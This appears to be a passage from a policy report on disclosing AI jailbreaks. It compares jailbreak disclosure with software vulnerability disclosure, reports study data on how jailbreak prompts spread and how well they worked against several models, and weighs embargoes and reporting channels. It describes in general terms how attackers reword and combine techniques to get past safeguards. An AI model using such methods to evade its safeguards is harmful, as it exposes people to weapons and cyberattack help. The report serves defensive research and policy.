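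In the worked example, if attacks doubled, the fix would have to stop half of them for publication to break even. If they rose 100,000-fold, it would have to stop 99.999%. But attacks before and after disclosure may not be equally harmful. The earlier ones were probably aimed at chosen victims who had almost no defence, whereas Symantec's software detected the later ones, and many of those may have failed.

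The 18 flaws are also unusual because attackers had found all of them worth exploiting before anyone else knew about them. A typical published flaw may attract much less interest. Disclosure also often comes with a patch, which attackers can study to find the flaw it fixes, so some of the rise might have happened even if the vendor had released the patch without mentioning the flaw.

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that went straight to the public with flaws whose finders had used a more limited form of disclosure. This comparison is closer to the argument about catalogues, since all the flaws eventually became public. According to a summary from Temple University, the attack data came from intrusion-detection systems at a security provider's client firms in 2006 and 2007.

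Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks hardly changed. Ransbotham and Mitra add in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016) that attacks also ended sooner, so full disclosure added about as many attacks early on as it prevented later. The effect was stronger when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of busy security teams.

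Equal numbers of attacks may not do equal harm, since an attack in the first week is more likely to hit an unpatched computer. The firms in the study also paid for professional monitoring. A small business that installs patches a month late would probably do worse under full disclosure than those firms did.

### How jailbreak prompts spread in 2023

There seems to be no similar study comparing jailbreaks that became public immediately with those that became public later. The closest evidence is on how people share jailbreak prompts and how long the prompts work.

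In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The people who shared the prompts had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts. Nearly four fifths of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept improving and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

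Most of the prompts did not spread far. Shen and colleagues grouped them by similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small family appeared on two sites and lasted 42 days. Larger families reached seven sites and lasted 208 days on average, probably because people kept copying and altering prompts that worked. Many people in the Goldilocks zone evidently reused other people's jailbreaks, at least in 2023.

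Some people who shared prompts tried to keep them private. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and comments on Discord asked people not to post the prompts publicly in case somebody detected them. At least these attackers believed that publicity would help defenders.

Shen and colleagues then tested prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They used questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI prohibited.

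| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| November 2023, after automatic rewording | up to 38.8% | up to 85.7% |

The November version seemed to recognise the prompts themselves. It refused even to add one and one when the request included a known jailbreak. Small changes to the prompts' wording restored much of their effect, usually within ten attempts.

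The update stopped about 85% of what had worked in March when measured by average success, and about 43% when measured against reworded prompts. The break-even point in the worked example was 60%, so the update could make publication look helpful or harmful depending on whether attackers reworded their prompts. These percentages come from tests on a fixed list of questions, and the real effect would depend on how many people gave up after the first refusal.

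It is also unclear whether OpenAI made the update because of the public prompts, a private report from Shen and colleagues, or its own research. One highly effective prompt had been online for more than 240 days, so publicity alone had not produced a quick fix.

### Whether ordinary users adopt advanced attacks

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied a broader group of users. It analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations, drawn from 2.2 million in six public datasets, two of which came from hacking events. It measured how complex the users' messages were, for instance by how varied the vocabulary was and how predictable the text was to a language model.

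Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period to show a trend, users' messages did not become more complex, and the models' replies became less toxic after an update in June 2023. Creo and colleagues infer that human ingenuity limits the jailbreaks people write for themselves, and that defenders can keep up. They worry that researchers could upset this balance by publishing more sophisticated attacks for ordinary people to copy.

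The worry is reasonable, but the data provide little evidence for or against it. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both sides as toxic. This measure would include a user and a chatbot swearing at each other but miss a user who politely obtained a phishing email. Researchers had already published some complex attacks before many of these conversations took place. If ordinary users had adopted those attacks in large numbers, complexity should have risen. Either few users adopted them, or those who did used them for requests that the software did not rate as toxic.

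### Public techniques against 2026 models

The prompts from 2023 targeted models with much weaker safeguards than the best ones have now. FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models in July 2026 also tested whether public techniques still work. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the ideas instead of copying prompts because they expected developers to have blocked any widely circulated exact wording.

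Timm and colleagues randomly combined the components into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
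|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

All four developers could have read the same public sources, but only two had apparently built defences that stopped every combination. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that defenders benefit only if somebody applies the fix. It also suggests that a fix can cover much more than the wording of known prompts, since the combinations were new.

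Skill still made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. A list of techniques is therefore more useful to someone who already knows which ones work well together. But a beginner with the right software could make up for a lack of skill by trying many combinations. FAR.AI's cost estimates, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are for this kind of random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

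The zeros should be read with some caution because the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but work better against strong safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon. But their automated graders missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low.

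### Whether published attacks have improved defences

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of testing and improvement. Anthropic introduced extra classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent in July. Published attacks probably helped, because developers need examples to train and test classifiers. But both companies also test their own models and pay outsiders to test them, and nobody has measured how much each source contributed.

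The clearest example of a quick repair in 2026 was the new classifier for Fable 5, which followed a private report from Amazon. But the US government had taken an interest by then, so Anthropic was under much more pressure than a private report usually brings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google is less optimistic, saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the subject well but also has an interest in developers acting on test results.

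Private reports don't always lead to action. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok, with screenshots of what the model had written about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have used the report without telling him. Still, nine months later, FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in any of the other three models it tested.

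On the previous version, Grok 4.3, ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests. None of those worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. The developer had evidently strengthened one area, but public knowledge of the techniques had not led it to protect the others.

### Attackers who leave no trace

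All of these studies depend on attacks that somebody could observe. Bilge and Dumitras could find an early attack only if anti-virus software later learned to recognise the file. Shen and colleagues could collect prompts only from places they could access. An attacker who found a jailbreak, told nobody and used it rarely would not appear in either dataset.

Such attackers may have good reason to wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, points out that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover. The jailbreak would also be worth more on a later, more capable model, provided it still worked. The value of waiting *t* months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

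value = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d)

Here *h* is the jailbreak's half-life in months, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working, and *d* is the number of months models take to double in capability. The first part falls as the jailbreak becomes more likely to fail, and the second rises as models improve. The best time to use the jailbreak is after *h*/ln 2 − *d* months, or immediately if that is negative.

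The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. At that rate, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months would gain most by waiting about 13 months, which would nearly double the jailbreak's expected value. The attacker would gain almost nothing by waiting if the half-life were three months or less.

If attackers do think this way, publication could increase attacks at first while reducing what attackers expect to gain. Suppose it cut the half-life of a hoarded jailbreak from 12 months to three. The attacker would use the jailbreak at once, but would expect to get only about half as much from it. A researcher who counted attacks for the next month would record the extra attacks but not the attacker's smaller expected gain.

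The essay offers no evidence that anyone is saving jailbreaks for later use, though its author thinks some well-funded groups probably are. The model also assumes that an attacker can guess the half-life, and that each doubling in capability adds the same amount of value. Criminals who need money soon may not care how much a jailbreak will be worth later.

These studies also cannot show what would have happened without publication. Published flaws may differ from unpublished ones, because researchers may choose to publish those they consider less dangerous or those a vendor has ignored. Statistical adjustments can correct only for differences that somebody recorded. For jailbreaks, developers could get better evidence by searching their past logs for each technique that becomes public. If 40 accounts a week had been using a technique before publication and 400 used it afterwards, the developer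 would know roughly how many attackers already had it. However, the developer would miss attempts that its detectors did not recognise, and would have little reason to publish embarrassing results.

### AI that finds attacks by itself

If AI models can discover jailbreaks without help, attackers may stop needing catalogues. FAR.AI's random search is some evidence for this, since it found universal jailbreaks for two leading models at little cost. But the search started with 67 components that people had mostly taken from public sources. It made a collection of techniques easier to use, but did not show that attackers could manage without one.

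Better AI could move both ends of what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. If Fussell is right, more beginners could use a technical description. Meanwhile, skilled attackers could more often discover the technique themselves, so publication would help them less. A catalogue might therefore become more useful to beginners for a few years before it became less useful to everyone.

Defenders can use the same tools. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could generate millions of combinations and use the results to train safeguards. They argue that if cheap software can find a weakness, a developer should be able to find and repair it too. Some developers seem better able to do this than others, given how Grok and Gemini performed.

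Suppose, in the worked example, that AI tools let more attackers find the jailbreak on their own, so there would be 300 attacks without publication, and publication would add only 50. The fix still stops 40% of attacks. If the developer fixes the jailbreak only after publication, publishing cuts the number of successful attacks from 300 to 210. But if the developer has already used the same tools to find and fix it, publishing raises the number from 180 to 210, because it helps only the attackers who had not found the jailbreak themselves.

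## Publishing in part: levels of detail, embargoes and trusted sharing

Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can give different people different amounts of detail, at different times, instead of posting everything or telling nobody. If a tester finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots, the companies need the exact prompt to reproduce the problem. A hospital that uses one of the chatbots mostly needs to know what could go wrong and how to limit the damage.

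### Publishing the technique without the prompt

The simplest compromise is to describe the technique in general terms and withhold the working prompt. Miessler's fellow testers do this with prompts that worked against clients, and *ADVERSA* makes its prompts available to other researchers only on request. CERT, the clearing house for software flaws, took a similar approach in 2000, when it decided to start publishing unpatched flaws but still refused to publish code that exploited them, as Government Technology reported.

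The tester in the example would get public credit, and security teams would get a name for the attack and an idea of what to test. The three developers would get the prompt privately. But other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment without asking for the prompt, and customers would have to trust the tester's claim that the jailbreak worked.

A general description of an attack stops only readers who can't write the prompt themselves. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert turned public ideas into many new jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, which suggests how much a skilled reader can do. But the researchers could read published prompts as well as descriptions, so the tests don't show how much they could have done with descriptions alone.

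A description can also lead readers to the prompts it omits. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), which describes additions to ATLAS, includes no jailbreak prompts, but it mentions someone who regularly posts jailbreaks online and keeps a public collection of them. Leaving out the reference would have slowed a beginner slightly, but it would also have made the claim harder for a defender to check.

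### MITRE's protected incident sharing

MITRE runs a more private service alongside its public ATLAS database. In October 2024 it announced AI Incident Sharing, which it had developed with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public form, and a group of trusted organisations receives an anonymised version. According to Colter and colleagues, useful details include the affected system, the attacker and how the incident was detected.

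The service is useful to a bank that wants to warn others about an attack without alarming its own customers. Members can learn about incidents that the victims would never describe in public. MITRE already runs a similar exchange for aviation safety data.

Everyone else has to rely on what MITRE publishes in ATLAS, which can still be quite specific. One case study names Ray, a widely used AI software framework, and describes how attackers exploited a missing security check for seven months. The attackers stole sensitive information and used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

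To join the trusted group that MITRE announced, someone submits an incident, and MITRE then considers their organisation for membership. A small clinic with a booking chatbot might therefore have no incident to submit until someone had attacked the chatbot, and MITRE could still turn the clinic down.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the service works. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up the sharing of anonymised incidents. Cunningham and Dotter reviewed the wider project in May 2026 and reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS and a first "rapid response" report, but did not mention the protected service.

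### How CERT/CC coordinates a disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows after an agreed delay. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, the same CERT that changed its policy in 2000. CERT/CC describes a process with these main steps:

1. The finder submits a report. CERT/CC checks it and decides whether to help. It may decline if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
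2. CERT/CC contacts the company responsible for the product and sets an embargo, a period in which it keeps the flaw private. This typically lasts 45 days from the first attempt at contact.
3. CERT/CC helps the company develop and test a patch if necessary, and warns other companies that build on the product.
4. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft notice to the company and the finder for comment.
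5. On the agreed date, CERT/CC publishes the notice, which explains the flaw and how to get the patch or reduce the risk. The flaw usually also gets an entry in the CVE list.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, if CERT/CC first tried to contact a company about a flaw on 3 March, it would normally publish the flaw on 17 April, even if the company never replied or no patch existed. The company gets time to fix the flaw but can't keep it secret by doing nothing. If the company disagrees with the notice, it can add a statement, which CERT/CC prints word for word. The finder gets credit and can publish at any time.

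Before CERT/CC publishes the flaw, it may tell trusted experts and companies that can help with a solution, its own sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. A small business has to wait until the flaw is published, which usually takes about six weeks.

The policy allows CERT/CC to publish earlier if a threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC can publish later if the repair requires difficult changes, such as a new industry standard. A dangerous jailbreak that nobody can fully block could meet both conditions, so the policy does not settle when CERT/CC should publish it.

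### Why the process breaks down for jailbreaks

The tester with a jailbreak for three chatbots would struggle to follow a process like this. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what developers offered instead. The weapons programmes in the table cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Ways to report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (weapons) | Bounty programme, by application | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
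| OpenAI (weapons) | Bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Programme open to anyone | No payment; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Google | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No way to describe the method and no promise of a response |
| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | Email address | Only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's 2025 report |

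Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, though this slightly simplifies Google's policy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Google might therefore accept a report of a prompt that exposes another user's data, but not a report of a prompt that only produces weapons advice.

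A tester may also worry about being punished, because trying to get dangerous answers from a model breaks most developers' rules, and promises not to pursue good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), written in support of a proposal with 34 authors, asked developers to protect independent researchers.

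Bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they report, could give testers both permission and money. However, the bounty programmes that cover weapons come with non-disclosure agreements. A developer has good reason to keep a working prompt secret while it prepares a fix, but these agreements can silence a tester indefinitely, unlike a CERT/CC embargo, which ends. It is also unclear whether a tester who had signed one could warn the other two companies about the same jailbreak.

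Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Requiring an agreement to keep prompts private may therefore lead some people to publish them.

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria that outsiders can't see, and they benefit from giving low ratings. Gleave finds that developers dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act, even though FAR.AI has contacts in the industry.

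### The developers' reasons

Google offers no disclosure programme because, in its view, jailbreaks take long-term work to repair. If Google is right, a 45-day embargo would often end before the repair was ready. But that is a better reason to lengthen the embargo than to leave people with no suitable place to send a report. People working on a long-term repair need examples of what goes wrong, and a feedback button that records only the model's answer gives them little to study.

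An open channel would also attract trivial reports, such as those from people who got a chatbot to swear, and someone has to test each one. Even CERT/CC turns away valid reports when it is short of staff, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users could receive far more reports, many of them trivial.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers also fear being sued. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a danger could later help prove that a developer had been negligent. The evidence that this fear affects how companies handle jailbreak reports is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. But a company could support such a bill and still read the jailbreak reports it receives.

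### Proposals for a clearing house

Under the agreements Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, testers could not publish full prompts or harmful answers. They could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, and they could tell governments and other affected developers about it.

Developers would also accept reports all year, instead of running bounties that last a month or two. They would publish severity criteria detailed enough for, say, a biosecurity expert to apply. Ideally, a tester who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

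In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who submitted each report, rate the jailbreak, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each model's repairs took.

The tester could then reach all three companies with one report. However, the clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, so thieves would have a strong reason to break in. It would also depend on money from the companies it judged, although a fixed levy on all of them would make it harder for any one to apply pressure.

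CNAS proposed a government process, run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that would do much of the same work. Officials could put more pressure on a slow developer than a non-profit could. But a researcher in another country might hesitate to send a working jailbreak to an American intelligence agency, especially if that agency helped decide what the public could know.

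### Newer reporting channels

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can also report it to other developers. This is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure than Anthropic's weapons programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to US government pressure over Fable 5's hacking abilities. Weapons jailbreaks may also need tighter rules, since a single leaked answer could help someone build a weapon. That risk would justify withholding the prompt and the answer, but it would hardly justify banning any mention that a jailbreak once existed.

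The cyber programme's main weakness is that it doesn't pay. Anthropic itself has warned that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. In its September statement about critical jailbreaks, Anthropic didn't disclose how many less serious ones people had submitted, or how quickly it had dealt with them.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, which was released on 1 July and is meant to make it easier to report a flaw to several organisations. Sending a dozen reports to different places could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that one form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two forms asked whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to, although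 the people who handle reports consider this critical for deciding what to deal with first.

The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site directs people reporting such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, the finder has to complete only six of up to 30 fields. The software turns the answers into a standard report, which the finder can download or send to chosen developers, government agencies and databases.

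The tester could send the report to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go into the system that CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it seems worthwhile, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The tester could then have an established coordinator for all three chatbots without waiting for a new institution.

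At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave still considered it early-stage a month later. Sending a report to more companies will help only if someone at those companies reads it. Longpre and colleagues also warn that large organisations may find it easier than small developers to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. The site does not keep a central store of reports, in order to reduce the risk of theft.

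Developers can also pass reports to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the tester's three companies were all members, the first to receive the jailbreak could warn the other two. The public would not see the exchange but would benefit if all three then improved their safeguards.

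It is unclear how much members share. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers give flaw reports to competitors, though confidential sharing might leave no evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. The severity rating that the Forum had proposed by November could help, since members could agree to share every jailbreak rated above a certain level. Developers outside the Forum would still need another source of warnings.

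### Withholding almost everything

Companies sometimes withhold nearly all the details. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first, and they named neither the algorithms nor their methods. Defenders could still act, because newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses. A hospital that received an equally vague warning about its chatbot could do little except switch it off or change supplier. The secrecy also did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged. A few days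 earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on the newer standards, which added to the confusion. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the secret discovery through classified American channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). A government without such channels would have had to rely on the public statements.

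### Who gets left out of trusted groups

Trusted groups tend to consist of organisations that are already well connected. The sixteen organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their work on ATLAS are all based in wealthy countries, although some, such as Standard Chartered, also serve customers in poorer ones. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts about FLARE-AI, but acknowledge that most of the organisations involved were North American or European. A hospital in Malawi might hear about a jailbreak much later than a hospital in Boston that uses the same model, or might not hear about it at all.

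A group large enough to include most small defenders would probably struggle to keep a prompt secret. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. Over a 45-day embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 14% in a group of ten (1 − 0.99¹⁵) and 95% in a group of 200 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Many small defenders don't need to see the jailbreak prompt, though. If a hospital uses a hosted chatbot, the developer's fix protects it even if nobody there has heard of the jailbreak. But if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it has to install any new safeguards itself. The group could send it a tested filter or advice on limiting what the model can do, without the prompt. An attacker who obtained the filter might learn something from it, but less than from the prompt.

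### When there is no complete repair

An embargo makes most sense when someone can use the time to fix the problem. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready about three weeks after Amazon contacted officials, so a 45-day embargo would have been long enough. With an open-weight model, the embargo might end while thousands of people are still using old copies that nobody can update.

Even for hosted models, it can be hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic tested a new defence for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results suggest that a developer should test a repair again when attack methods improve, though they don't show that Anthropic's defence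 had failed, because GPT-5.5 is another company's model.

A fixed deadline avoids an argument about whether a repair is complete. Suppose the tester gives all three developers 45 days and only two finish their repairs in time. The tester could then publish a general description and keep the prompt private. A skilled attacker might be able to use the description against the third company's chatbot, but that company's customers would learn that they shouldn't rely on the chatbot's safeguards. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, those customers would have needed the warning sooner.
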